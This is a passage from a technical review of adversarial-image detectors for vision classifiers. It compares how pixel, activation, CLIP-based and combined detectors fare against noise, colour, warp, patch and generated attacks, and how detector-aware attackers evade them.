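Bhattad and colleagues found that cAdv images with larger colour changes got past defences more often. MagNet might also detect an attack such as Natural Color Fool, which takes its colours from real photographs, less often than one that uses random hues, but Dabouei and colleagues' test predates Natural Color Fool.

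### Does a miss reflect the detector or its training?

The second row of the table shows how much training affects a defence's results. A classifier trained on SmoothFool images with a blur width of 1 resisted hue and saturation shifts better than any other defence in the study, although its training set contained no recoloured images. It was less successful against SmoothFool at larger blur widths. It was also the weakest defence against DeepFool, so training on one class of perturbation may have reduced protection against another.

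The same may be true of detectors that use pixel statistics. Bonnet and colleagues cite earlier claims that the Spatial Rich Model and another set of local features can detect blurring, gamma correction and splicing (pasting part of one picture into another). Other researchers used this approach in an image forensics competition.

Gamma correction is a colour curve like those in the previous section. It scales pixel values to between 0 and 1 and raises them to a fixed power. A power of 0.8 enlarges small differences between neighbouring pixels by about a third in dark areas (grey level 20) and shrinks them by about a sixth in bright ones (level 200). The Spatial Rich Model counts thousands of combinations of such differences, so it could plausibly learn this pattern from examples.

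A steganalysis detector trained only on FGSM images may miss a recoloured image, even if its features record the change, because it never learned the relevant pattern. Training can't help when the features contain no trace of the change, as when an attacker adds the same amount to every pixel.

### Ordinary photo editing

A detector that learns to recognise gamma correction will also flag photographs that people have brightened for harmless reasons. Baia and colleagues chose Instagram-style filters because these filters are so common in everyday pictures that viewers hardly notice them.

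Suppose people have edited the colours of 30% of the honest photographs a service receives, and a detector flags 90% of edited pictures. It then raises a false alarm on 27% of honest uploads. If 100 of a million images are attacks, the detector raises about 270,000 false alarms and catches at most 100 attacks. The same detector could have a false-positive rate near zero on a test set of unedited photographs.

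Fazlija and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a general model from 2024 that accepts images, to rate images one at a time on the same scale as their human participants, with similar instructions. In the table, a negative rating, meaning probably or definitely modified, counts as a detection.

| Images | Rated as modified |
|---|---|
| Natural Color Fool | 94.7% |
| cAdv | 90.2% |
| Hue and saturation shift | 89.1% |
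| AdvPP (made with an image generator) | 29.5% |

It gave 95.8% of the real photographs a positive rating, so its false-positive rate was at most 4.2%. These detection rates are far higher than those of the image filters. Checking a million images would have cost about $1,655 at June 2025 prices.

But Fazlija and colleagues had selected the real photographs by hand and left out any with apparent modifications. That suited their aim of testing whether the attacks look genuine, but it means the 4.2% doesn't cover pictures with a vintage filter or heavy saturation. Attacking an adversarially trained target may also have made the recolouring more conspicuous than usual. The experiment shows that GPT-4o can recognise strong recolouring, but it didn't test whether the model can tell an attack from an ordinary edit.

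Sometimes nothing in an image can distinguish an adversarial edit from an innocent one. If an attacker shifts every hue by a tenth of the colour wheel and a photographer applies the same shift to the same picture for effect, the resulting images are identical. The only difference is that the attacker chose the shift because it changes the classifier's answer. This hardly matters to a service that only needs correct labels, because it would benefit from flagging any edit that misleads the classifier, but a service that blocks the accounts of suspected attackers would also punish innocent users.

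### Combinations without a published rate

*Rethinking the Threat and Accessibility of Adversarial Attacks against Face Recognition Systems* (2024) tested the detector LID (local intrinsic dimensionality) against AdvColor, a colour attack on face recognition. LID measures how an image's nearest neighbours are spread out in the network's internal representation. Its area under the curve was only 0.71. The paper attributes even this score to AdvColor's drastic changes to pixel values, which suggests that subtler recolouring would be harder to detect.

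The tests of steganalysis and Fourier detectors in the earlier sections did not include colour attacks or perturbations from SmoothFool or image-guided smoothing. The 3×3 filter would probably miss most low-frequency perturbations, but SRNet and the Spatial Rich Model might or might not detect them.

| Detector | Smooth perturbations | Colour attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Steganalysis and pixel differences | Not in these tests | Not in these tests |
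| Fourier magnitudes | Not in these tests | Not in these tests |
| Single bit-depth or median filter | Not in these tests | 6–14% (hue and saturation shift, ResNet-50) |
| 14 filter settings together | 81% (TI-BIM, partly smooth) | 25–27%, with an unknown false-positive rate |
| MagNet | Fooling rates only | Fooling rates only |
| LID | Not in this test | Area under the curve of 0.71 (AdvColor) |
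| GPT-4o | Not in this test | 89–95%, with unedited photographs for comparison |

Some newer studies also omit colour attacks. *AED-PADA* (2024) tests its detector on seven attacks absent from training. One of them, TI-FGSM, blurs its gradients as TI-BIM does, but none recolours the image. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a detector on PGD images and tests it on Carlini–Wagner, MI-FGSM, AutoAttack and an attack called Flow. It reports strong results on all four, but none is a colour attack.

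Such tests would need both recoloured adversarial images and clean photographs with ordinary colour edits, with a separate false-positive rate for the edited photographs. Without those photographs, a detector that flags any colour edit would appear to be very good at detecting colour attacks.

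## Detectors that read the network's own response, and attacks missing from their training

Noise, a tint and a warp leave different traces in a picture, but any of them that fools a neural network classifier must change its activations, the numbers that its units produce as they process the image. The network computes its label from these numbers, so if the activations of the last layers stayed the same, the label would too. A detector that reads activations might therefore cover perturbations that no pixel test covers.

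A detector that reads the network's activations never receives the original image, so it can't measure what an attack changed. It can only check whether the activations are unusual for the label the network assigned. If an attack gives a photograph of a cat the same activations as a real photograph of a dog, the detector will find nothing unusual. Only experiments can show how often attacks get that close, and the rate may differ between attacks that add noise and attacks that change colours.

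### Measures of unusual activity

Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth, in *SafetyNet*, proposed that attacks produce patterns of late-layer activation that natural images don't. Their simplest detector compares the activation of each unit in a late layer with a threshold and records a 1 or a 0. A support vector machine then compares the resulting code with stored codes from clean and adversarial images. After training on an L∞ attack, this detector detected other attacks better than an earlier one that read the exact activations. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the coarse codes, which discard details specific to one attack. DeepFool was harder to detect on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, probably because with a thousand classes it can often reach a wrong label without producing unusual activations.

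Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, introduced the LID detector from the previous section. It estimates the dimension around an image from how quickly the number of neighbouring images grows with distance in the network's activation space. When the search radius doubles, the number of neighbours doubles if the points lie along a line, quadruples if they lie on a surface and grows eightfold if they fill a solid. Ordinary images occupy a thin part of the space, so their dimension is low. An attack that can change every pixel separately may leave that part in many directions, so the dimension around its images should be higher.

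That reasoning applies better to noise than to colour, because a hue and saturation shift has only two adjustable numbers and so gives no similar reason to expect a high dimension. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, found the measure ineffective even against noise attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10 when the attacker had made the images on another network.

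Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, measure how far an image's activations lie from the nearest class average. Their score is

M(x) = max over c of −(f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

where f(x) is the list of activations, μ_c is its average over the training images of class c, and Σ is the covariance, which describes how activations vary within classes. This is the negative of the squared Mahalanobis distance, so unusual images have low scores.

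Dividing by the covariance matters because some activations vary much more than others. Suppose two uncorrelated activations have variances of 1 and 100. An image that differs from the class average by 5 in the first has a squared distance of 25/1 = 25. One that differs by 10 in the second has a squared distance of 100/100 = 1, so it is ordinary for the class even though it differs by more.

The full detector combines the scores of several layers. On a ResNet, with the threshold set to pass 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images, it detected 95.8% of Carlini–Wagner images, compared with 82.9% for LID. Lee and colleagues also report that a detector tuned on FGSM images could detect BIM, DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. At the same 5% false-positive rate, the score flagged 96.4% of photographs from SVHN, a set of house numbers that the CIFAR-10 classifier had not learned. It evidently responds to unfamiliar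 content as well as to noise. This could help it detect strange colours, but it would also flag harmless photographs of unfamiliar subjects.

The Fourier detectors that read feature maps, described earlier, are also of this kind.

### How to read a cross-attack test

A cross-attack test trains a detector on some attacks and tests it on another. Papers usually call the new attack "unseen", but a new algorithm may produce much the same kind of perturbation. AutoAttack begins with a version of PGD and uses the same kind of bound. MI-FGSM is BIM with momentum, so each step keeps part of the direction of the previous ones. Carlini–Wagner usually works with the L2 norm, but it too changes each pixel separately. A detector trained on PGD can do well on all of these without having learned anything about recolouring.

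In a typical example from *Provable Adversarial Detection*, a detector trained on PGD and one other attack caught all the Carlini–Wagner images in the test. Its overall accuracy was 97.5%, which implies a false-positive rate of about 5% if half the images were clean. The result is good evidence that detection transfers from one kind of pixel noise to another. Most of the combinations that Yang and colleagues tried with *FeatureLens* give the same kind of evidence, since three of their four attacks were FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner.

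A warp is a much larger departure. The attack in *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (2018) moves pixels instead of adding to them. It gives each pixel of the new image a small displacement (Δu, Δv) and reads the value at that position in the original. The position usually falls between pixels, so the attack blends the nearest ones. The full set of displacements is a flow field. The attack adjusts it to fool the classifier while keeping a penalty low, which *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (2018) writes as

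Σ √((Δuᵢ − Δuⱼ)² + (Δvᵢ − Δvⱼ)²)

summed over neighbouring pixels i and j. The penalty limits how differently neighbours move and takes no account of how much their values change.

For example, if a row of pixels has the values 100, 100, 200 and 200 and the attack shifts everything by half a pixel, the second value becomes 150. That is a rise of 50 grey levels, about six times the common bound of 8, although the same shift changes nothing in areas where neighbouring pixels have equal values. The penalty is zero because all the pixels moved by the same amount.

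Blending also averages neighbouring pixels. A half-pixel shift in one direction reduces independent camera noise by about 29%, so a detector that tests for extra noise would measure less than usual. A detector trained on PGD images could even have learned to treat lower noise as a sign that an image is clean.

A cross-attack score is easier to interpret alongside the score the same design gets after training on the test attack. The difference shows how much performance the detector loses when that attack is missing from its training. Low scores in both cases would suggest that the signal itself is weak.

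### From PGD to a warp

*Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (October 2026) allows this comparison. The detector uses CLIP, a model that places images and text in a common space and scores how well they match. It compares the image with 70 general prompts about animals, vehicles, people, food, objects, scenes and plants. An attack that changes how CLIP classifies the image may also change how well the image matches these prompts.

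The detector condenses the 70 similarities into 43 numbers. Twenty-eight of them describe the strength and spread of the response within the seven categories. Others measure whether related prompts respond alike, how far the strongest categories depart from their values on clean images, and how much the response changes when the detector shifts or blurs the image slightly or alters its contrast. A small neural network classifies the 43 numbers, while CLIP stays unchanged.

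The experiments used three versions of CLIP and three datasets: CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and STL-10, which has larger photographs in ten classes. Every attack with a pixel bound had a bound of about 8 or 10 grey levels. The Flow attack was a warp of the type described above. The table gives areas under the ROC curve in per cent, averaged here over the nine combinations of dataset and model.

| Test attack | Detector trained on the same attack | Detector trained on PGD | Range when trained on PGD |
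|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack | 98.4 | 96.8 | 92.2–99.8 |
| MI-FGSM | 97.8 | 95.0 | 92.4–99.5 |
| Carlini–Wagner, L2 | 98.1 | 94.5 | 90.4–98.7 |
| Flow (warp) | 99.6 | 92.8 | 90.1–96.6 |

Of the four attacks, the warp is the easiest to detect for a detector trained on it and the hardest for one trained on PGD. Training on PGD instead of the tested attack lowers detection performance by 1.6 points for AutoAttack and 6.8 for the warp, where the chance that a warped image scores below a clean one rises from 0.4% to 7.2%. The profile clearly records warps, but a detector trained on noise learns only part of the pattern. On Tiny-ImageNet, AutoAttack was especially close to the training attack because the researchers ran it in a 20-step fallback mode, and their PGD also took 20 steps.

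A detector with an area of 93% may still miss many attacks at a practical threshold. In a separate test on PGD images, simplified versions of the detector with areas of about 95% caught only 74% to 76% of attacks at a 5% false-positive rate. The full version, with an area of 98.7%, caught 93%. If warps follow the same pattern, a detector trained on PGD would miss at least a quarter of them at that false-positive rate.

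CLIP's confidence in its chosen class, a much simpler score that requires no training on attacks, sometimes works as well as the profile. Against warps on CIFAR-10, its areas were 93.7% to 95.8%, about the same as those of the profile trained on PGD. On STL-10, however, the areas for confidence were only 72% to 79%, while those for the profile stayed above 90%. The profile is more consistent but takes about 29 milliseconds per image, compared with 6 for confidence.

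### Many known attacks and one unknown attack

A defender could train on many attacks at once. Ben Hmida and Khan (2026) tested this in *NeuroTrace* but warn against treating success on a mixture of known attacks as success on unknown ones.

The detector represents the classifier's whole computation as a graph. Each node is a unit or channel with summary statistics of its activation, and each edge is a connection with its learned weight. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the graph has about 2,300 nodes and 109,000 edges. A graph neural network learns to separate clean from adversarial computations. The idea is that an attack may disturb how activity passes from layer to layer even when no single layer looks very abnormal.

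The six image attacks were FGSM, PGD, a version of PGD from AutoAttack, Square Attack, SPSA and SIA. The last three are black-box attacks, which don't use the target network's gradients. The table gives true-positive rates at a 1% false-positive rate.

| Training attacks | Test attacks | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| The test attack only | Each of the six | 89–99% |
| All six together | Each of the six | 100% |
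| The three black-box attacks | The three white-box attacks | 97–100% |
| The three white-box attacks | The three black-box attacks | 93–100% |

Ben Hmida and Khan decline to call the second result "attack-agnostic" because the detector had been trained on all six attacks. They consider the last two rows their strongest evidence of transfer. But white-box and black-box describe what the attacker knows, not the form of the perturbation. All six attacks had an L∞ bound, so the detector was never tested on any other kind of perturbation.

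The size of the perturbations also limits what the results show, because many detectors catch large perturbations more easily. The bound was as high as 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 77 grey levels, nearly ten times the usual 8. The transfer tests seem to have been very small. The reported accuracy of 98.33%, precision of 96.77% and absence of missed attacks are exactly what a test on 30 adversarial and 30 clean images would give with one false alarm. With 30 clean images, a false-positive rate of 1% can only mean no false alarms, and the true rate could easily be several per cent.

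Extracting the graph took 16 to 21 seconds per image in the CIFAR-10 tests. At 16 seconds each, processing a million images one at a time would take about 185 days. Ben Hmida and Khan recommend the current version for investigations after an incident and other uses where delay is acceptable.

### Training only on clean images

A detector trained only on clean images doesn't favour any attack through its training data. *From Pixels to Trajectory* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced TRAIT, which applies this idea to the classifier's training history. Training a network usually takes many passes through the data, called epochs, and the developer can save a copy of the network after each one. Gao and colleagues saved 104 copies of a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10.

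For each new image, the detector works as follows:

1. All the saved copies classify the image.
2. The detector computes how much each copy's answer differs from the final network's answer, which gives a curve over the epochs.
3. A small neural network compresses the curve to remove noise.
4. A Fourier transform converts the result into frequencies.
5. A one-class classifier, which has learned the region that clean images occupy, flags anything outside it.

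The curves for clean and adversarial images overlap heavily, and detection depends mostly on how the curves are processed. At a 1% false-positive rate, the full detector caught 97.9% of BIM images. It caught 43% without the Fourier transform, and 9% without the transform or the compression.

At the same 1% setting, TRAIT caught between 96.3% and 99.8% of images from seven attacks on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. Five had an L∞ bound: FGSM, BIM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner and Boundary, which uses only the classifier's outputs. The other two were DeepFool and JSMA, a sparse attack and so a different class of attack. TRAIT caught more than 99.5% of the JSMA images, which is notable because the Spatial Rich Model did little better than guessing against another sparse attack on ImageNet.

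The design of a detector trained only on clean images can still depend on attacks, because researchers choose processing steps that work well in their tests. The image tests here contained no warps, recolouring or smooth perturbations. A different set of test attacks might have favoured different steps.

TRAIT also needs the saved copies and has to run them on every image. Gao and colleagues found that the first ten were almost enough. With only those, the detector caught 95.9% of FGSM images and 95.1% of PGD images at the 1% setting.

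*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) also avoids training on adversarial images. Its detector combines similarity scores from CLIP into one detection score and doesn't use the protected classifier, so a defender can keep the detector when the classifier changes.

### A new norm or a larger perturbation?

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, check the classifier with a second network, the verifier. They start the verifier as a copy of the classifier, then train it on adversarial images with their correct labels. If the classifier labels an image "ship" and the verifier gives "ship" a probability of 0.03, the anomaly score is 0.97.

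The researchers deliberately make the training images difficult. For each class, they select up to 256 activations in the classifier that best separate genuine members from adversarial images aimed at that class. They use this set, which they call an activation signature, to make adversarial images that produce activations similar to those of genuine ones. The signatures improved accuracy on clean images but didn't improve detection. For PGD on CIFAR-10, the area under the curve was 79.1% with the signatures and 83.2% without them.

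The verifier was trained on PGD attacks with a bound of 8 grey levels. The rates below are the percentages of successful attacks it caught at a false-positive rate of about 5%. They are not comparable with the rates of the detectors above, because every test attack was also designed to pass the verifier.

| Test attack | Limit | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | L∞, 8 grey levels | 38.8 | 41.7 | 46.9 |
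| APGD (adaptive step sizes) | L∞, 8 grey levels | 38.6 | 42.1 | 47.0 |
| AutoAttack, then refined with PGD | L∞, 8 grey levels | 39.0 | 43.0 | 46.9 |
| Carlini–Wagner style | L2, 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 62.0 |

The first three rows are nearly identical, although PGD was the only attack in training. This suggests that the three algorithms produce much the same images. With the L2 attack, the detection rate falls below the false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 and SVHN but rises on STL-10.

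The different image sizes may explain this. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so changing all of them by 8 grey levels gives an L2 distance of 1.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The limit of 3.0 allows a perturbation 1.7 times as large. STL-10 photographs are normally 96 by 96 pixels, and the same change at that size gives an L2 distance of 5.2, so the limit of 3.0 is stricter. The verifier system took about four times as long on STL-10 images, which suggests that the researchers kept them larger than the CIFAR-10 images. The failures on the smaller images may therefore come from larger perturbations as much as from the new norm. A cross-attack test can separate these two causes only if it matches the sizes of the perturbations.

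### Moving the detector to another classifier

*GraphRectify* (October 2026) addresses generalisation to new classifiers rather than new attacks. A detector that reads activations stops working properly when the owner replaces the classifier, because the new network represents images differently. GraphRectify keeps the main part of the old detector and trains a small adapter to translate the new network's activations for it.

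The reused detector had an average area under the curve of 0.877 across three datasets and three pairs of networks, compared with 0.840 for a detector trained from scratch on the new network. The gain was largest, from 0.781 to 0.850, when the detector was moved from a ResNet to MobileNetV2, which has a different architecture. But training from scratch worked better when only 1% of the training data was available. All four test attacks changed each pixel by at most 8 grey levels. The results support reusing the detector on a new classifier but provide no evidence about new classes of perturbation.

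### Classes that the recent tests leave out

The table sorts the image attacks in these five studies by the kind of change they make.

| Class | Response profiles | NeuroTrace | Learning to Verify | TRAIT | GraphRectify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise with an L∞ bound | PGD, MI-FGSM, AutoAttack | All six attacks | PGD, APGD, refined AutoAttack | FGSM, BIM, PGD, Carlini–Wagner, Boundary | FGSM, PGD, APGD style, Carlini–Wagner style |
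| Noise measured by L2 | Carlini–Wagner | None | Carlini–Wagner style | DeepFool | None |
| Sparse changes | None | None | None | JSMA | None |
| Warps | Flow | None | None | None | None |
| Smooth perturbations | None | None | None | None | None |
| Colour changes | None | None | None | None | None |
| Visible patches | None | None | None | None | None |
| Generated images | None | None | None | None | None |

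Of the 26 attacks in the table, counting NeuroTrace's six, 24 are pixel noise. The detectors may still work on the lower rows. A detector that reads activations should be more likely to react to a tint than one that looks for pixel noise, because the tint has to affect the network to succeed. But the high scores come almost entirely from the top two rows, and the one warp in the table caused the largest drop in detection when it was missing from the training data.

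### Older detectors against warps

NIC, the activation detector in the first section's CIFAR-10 table, caught about half of the rotated and shifted images, though with a false-positive rate of 10%.

The study of response profiles also tested Mahalanobis distance, LID and two other measures of distance or density in CLIP's image space. In this test the attacker optimised each image against the detector as well. The table gives areas under the curve as percentages.

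| Detector | PGD, CIFAR-10 | Flow, CIFAR-10 | PGD, STL-10 | Flow, STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 73.5 | 63.2 | 77.6 | 69.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 74.1 | 64.0 | 76.8 | 68.6 |
| Kernel density | 72.8 | 65.1 | 78.4 | 71.1 |
| LID | 68.4 | 61.7 | 67.0 | 62.7 |
| Response profiles | 82.4 | 76.9 | 86.0 | 84.1 |

Every detector did worse on the warp than on PGD. For LID, this fits the theory, since neighbouring pixels in a smooth warp must move alike, which leaves the attack fewer directions to choose from. On STL-10, performance dropped least for the response profile, perhaps because it also measures how the response changes when the image shifts slightly.

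### Visible patches

A patch leaves most of the image unchanged, but the attacker can use any pattern within it. The patch may need to produce very strong activations to outweigh the rest of the image. Attacks Meet Interpretability (AmI), a 2018 detector, is meant to exploit this in face recognition. It finds units that respond to features such as the eyes, nose and mouth, strengthens them and weakens the others. If the network then identifies a different person, AmI flags the image, on the assumption that the first answer depended on something other than the face.

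Ma and Ye (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Detection Through Model Explanation*, retested AmI and found that its results depend heavily on β, the setting that controls the strengthening. They could match the published rates only by choosing a new value of β for each attack. The table shows the percentage of adversarial images caught. The patch and glasses attacks each have two versions that differ in the choice of target person.

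| Attack | Default β of 60 | β tuned to the attack | Tuned value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 19 and 40 | 97 and 98 | 8 |
| Glasses | 36 and 44 | 85 and 85 | 19 and 16.5 |
| FGSM | 66 | 91 | 12 |
| BIM | 61 | 90 | 14 |

A defender doesn't know which attack is coming, so the rates at the default setting are more realistic. Ma and Ye point out that AmI's original test set contained only adversarial images, so the tuned rates don't measure false alarms.

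Another of their experiments suggests that AmI's false alarm rate could be very high. They ran Carlini–Wagner attacks and counted how many images AmI flagged among those the original network still classified correctly. It flagged 10 of 4,251 with β at 60, and 4,948 of 5,385 (92%) with β at 5. These images had been through a failed attack, so they weren't ordinary photographs, and β was slightly lower than the 8 used for patches. Even so, AmI may have caught 97% and 98% of patches largely because it flags nearly every image.

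### Adversarial images from generative models

An attacker can also use an image generator to create a picture from scratch or alter an existing one. The generator has learned what natural images look like, so its output may contain neither pixel noise nor strange colours. In the test by Fazlija and colleagues, GPT-4o flagged 29.5% of the generated AdvPP images, about a third of its rate for recoloured ones.

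Detectors that read activations might do better or worse on generated images. The argument for LID is weaker for these images because a good generator keeps them close to natural ones instead of moving them in arbitrary directions. Mahalanobis distance could still detect an image whose activations fall between two classes, as they might when a picture has the shape of one animal and the texture of another, but it would miss an image whose activations fall well inside the wrong class.

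TRAIT has detected a generative attack on speech rather than images. The attack, SMACK, uses a generative model to change a recording's prosody (features such as rhythm and intonation) until a speech recogniser transcribes it incorrectly. At a 1% false-positive rate, TRAIT detected 95.7% of the successful adversarial recordings. Changing intonation is very different from adding faint noise, so this result gives some reason to try TRAIT on generated images.

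## Combining detectors, detector-aware attackers and the limits on coverage

Feature squeezing catches faint perturbations that Fourier detectors miss, and median smoothing catches sparse changes that the Spatial Rich Model misses. A defender could therefore run several detectors, one for each class of perturbation, and flag an image if any of them fires. The combination catches everything that any one detector catches, but it also raises all their false alarms.

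### What each added detector costs

Suppose five detectors each flag 5% of clean images, independently of one another. A clean image gets past all five with a probability of 0.95⁵ = 0.774, so the combination flags 22.6% of clean images. For n independent detectors with a false-positive rate of f each, the combined rate is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

A defender who wants a combined rate of 5% can solve this for f. With five detectors, f = 1 − 0.95^(1/5), or about 1%.

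| Independent detectors | Combined rate at 5% each | Rate each may have for 5% combined |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 2.5% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 0.5% |

The stricter thresholds let more attacks through. Feature squeezing, for example, missed many more attacks on CIFAR-10 when Xu and colleagues tightened its threshold. A defender who adds four detectors for other classes of perturbation may see a similar drop in detection for the class that the first detector covered.

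A loose combination can also seem to cover a class that it doesn't. If none of the five detectors responds to recolouring, each still flags about 5% of recoloured images by chance, and together they flag 22.6%. The 14 filter settings tested against ColorFool may be an example.

Real detectors are rarely independent. A grainy photograph may set off several pixel detectors at once, and this overlap lowers the combined false alarm rate. Two detectors that each flag 5% of clean images will together flag 10% if they never flag the same image, 7.5% if half of each one's false alarms coincide with the other's, and 5% if all of them do. For five such detectors, the combined rate can be anywhere from 5% to 25%. Setting each to 1% keeps the combined rate at or below 5% however they overlap, but a defender can usually do better by running all five together on clean images and adjusting their thresholds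 jointly.

However, detectors whose false alarms overlap often measure similar traces, so they may also miss the same attacks. Combining five near-copies of one detector, for example, adds almost no false alarms but also almost no coverage.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) reports an extreme case of accumulating false alarms. The paper retests a detector that runs one test on each of several layers of the classifier and accepts an image only if it passes every test. The detector's designers had reported that the first test caught 80% of adversarial images with no false alarms. In the retest on MNIST, the first test caught 62% of adversarial images from the Carlini–Wagner attack, with a false-positive rate of 37%. The full chain flagged 92% of clean images on MNIST and 98% on CIFAR-10.

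### Weighting the detectors instead

*Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks* (Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida, 2024) combines detectors by averaging the probabilities they give that an image is adversarial. The method weights the detectors differently for each image and needs no training data. Because the defender doesn't know which detector is right for a given image, the method chooses the weights that minimize the average's largest divergence from any single detector's probability.

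If three detectors give a probability of 0.01 and a fourth gives 0.90, the plain average is 0.23. The weighted average is about 0.42, because the fourth detector gets 47% of the weight instead of 25%. A single alarm therefore counts for more than in a plain average, but it doesn't determine the result by itself, as it would under the flag-if-any rule.

The experiments combined four small networks that take the classifier's output scores as input. All four were trained on PGD images with an L∞ bound and differed only in the objective that PGD maximised. Against one PGD attack with a different norm, one of the four detected nothing, but the combination had an area under the ROC curve of 92.1%, compared with 76.1% for the NSS detector. NSS was slightly better against small L∞ perturbations, which resemble the ones it was trained on.

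Granese and colleagues also derive a limit on the error for an attack that none of the detectors has learned:

error on new attack ≤ error on known attacks + d + disagreement about labels

Here d is twice the largest difference, over all sets of images, between the old and new attacks' probabilities of producing an image in that set. It is 0 if the two attacks produce the same images equally often and 2 if they never produce the same image. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the limit is uninformative once d reaches 1. Noise attacks and recolouring attacks probably produce very few of the same images, in which case the limit doesn't guarantee that a combination of noise detectors will catch recolouring.

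### Modelling ordinary images

A two-class detector learns a boundary between clean and adversarial examples. It labels every image as one or the other, even images unlike anything in training, so it may label an image with a strange tint as clean by accident. A one-class model, such as MagNet or TRAIT, learns the region that clean training images occupy and rejects anything outside it. It is usually less accurate than a two-class detector on the attacks that the two-class detector was trained on.

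The 1.5-class classifier is meant to combine the advantages of two-class and one-class models. It has a two-class model, a one-class model of clean images and a one-class model of altered images. A final one-class model makes the decision from their scores, so an attacker should have to fool all three.

Lorch, Schirrmacher and colleagues, in *On the Security of the One-and-a-Half-Class Classifier*, found that this often isn't so. They used a 50-number version of the SPAM features to recognise photographs that somebody had enlarged, blurred or median-filtered. Their attacker knew the whole system and made the smallest change that would pass an altered photograph off as an original. In the test on enlarged photographs, all 100 attacked images got past the final model, although the one-class model of originals had accepted only 19 of them. Lorch and colleagues traced such failures to three faults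 in how the final model combines the scores:

- **Scale.** The three scores can have very different ranges. For blurred photographs, those of the one-class models were smaller by almost a factor of 100, so the final model ignored them.
- **Size.** The final model's region of acceptance was too large and extended into areas that the individual models reject.
- **Shape.** The region was a rounded blob with the highest confidence at its centre. Images with middling scores therefore looked best, and images that all three models strongly accepted could fail.

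Their repair puts the scores on a common scale and accepts an image only if all three models do. The table gives the root-mean-square change, in grey levels, needed to pass an enlarged photograph off as an original. In the lower rows, the image must look more convincing than a given share of real originals.

| Requirement | Two-class model alone | 1.5-class classifier | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|---|
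| Just accepted | 0.193 | 0.224 | 0.264 |
| Above 1% of originals | 0.282 | 0.236 | 0.280 |
| Above 50% of originals | 0.322 | 0.285 | 0.343 |
| Above 90% of originals | 0.355 | 0.329 | 0.476 |

The original 1.5-class design was easier to fool than the two-class model inside it at every setting except the loosest. The repaired version was the hardest to fool in three of the four rows, but the attack still succeeded on at least 99% of images, with average changes of less than half a grey level.

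The repair flags an image if any of its three models rejects it, so it has the usual problem with false alarms. For median-filtered photographs, the one-class model of originals was only 95% accurate. To keep false alarms down, Lorch and colleagues had to let through images that this model mildly rejected, and at the two loosest settings the repaired version was then weaker than the two-class model alone.

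These tests concern photo manipulation, but they suggest what to expect from a similar detector for adversarial examples. A one-class model can flag a kind of change that nobody foresaw, if the change affects the model's features. A uniform shift in pixel values doesn't affect SPAM features, so a uniformly brightened image would remain inside the region of ordinary images.

### Ten detectors and an attacker who knows them

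Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Six were significantly less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker unaware of the detector, mostly because the original tests used weak attacks. One detector, a network that reads the classifier's inner layers, caught 99% of FGSM and JSMA images. Against the Carlini–Wagner attack, the best version the researchers could train caught 81%, with a false-positive rate of 28%.

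Another detector, proposed by Hendrycks and Gimpel, depended on a quirk of MNIST. It relied on their finding that adversarial digits make unusual use of certain patterns of pixels. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border of the image, which is nearly always pure black in MNIST and slightly brighter after an attack. On CIFAR-10, which has no such border, they found no detectable difference between adversarial and normal images.

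A detector-aware attacker defeated all ten detectors. The table shows how much larger the perturbation had to be for some of them, measured as average L2 distance with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. The kernel density detector measures how closely an image's activations resemble those of training images with the same label. The dropout detector switches off random units and measures how much the network's output varies.

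| Detector | Dataset | Size without detector | Size that also passes the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| Separate detection network | MNIST | 2.05 | 2.31 |
| Network on inner layers | CIFAR-10 | 0.169 | 0.227 |
| Kernel density | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.81 |
| Dropout | MNIST | 2.05 | 3.68 |
| Dropout | CIFAR-10 | about 0.2 | 1.1 |

Evading the kernel density detector required the largest change on MNIST, where people could begin to notice it, but the detector failed on CIFAR-10 even against an oblivious attacker. It scored 80% of the adversarial CIFAR-10 images as more typical of their class than the originals. Carlini and Wagner considered dropout the only one of the ten detectors not completely broken, although the CIFAR-10 images that evaded it still looked unaltered.

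The attacker didn't need access to the detector. In one test, the researchers trained their own copy of a defended classifier on different data and used it to create adversarial images. These images fooled the original classifier 98% of the time, with perturbations only 4% larger than the same indirect attack needed against an undefended classifier.

### Combined defences under attack

Several detectors together might be harder to evade than one. He, Wei and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Example Defenses* in 2017 with three of the ten detectors from Carlini and Wagner's study, rejecting an image if any of them flagged it. On CIFAR-10, the average perturbation that fooled the classifier and passed all three detectors had a size of 0.18, which is less than one grey level per pixel value, compared with 0.11 when there was no detector.

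They also made images to pass one detector and tried them on the other two.

| Images made to pass | Also passed the separate network | Also passed the inner-layer network | Also passed kernel density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate detection network | – | 43% | 96% |
| Inner-layer network | 51% | – | 92% |
| Kernel density | 21% | 18% | – |

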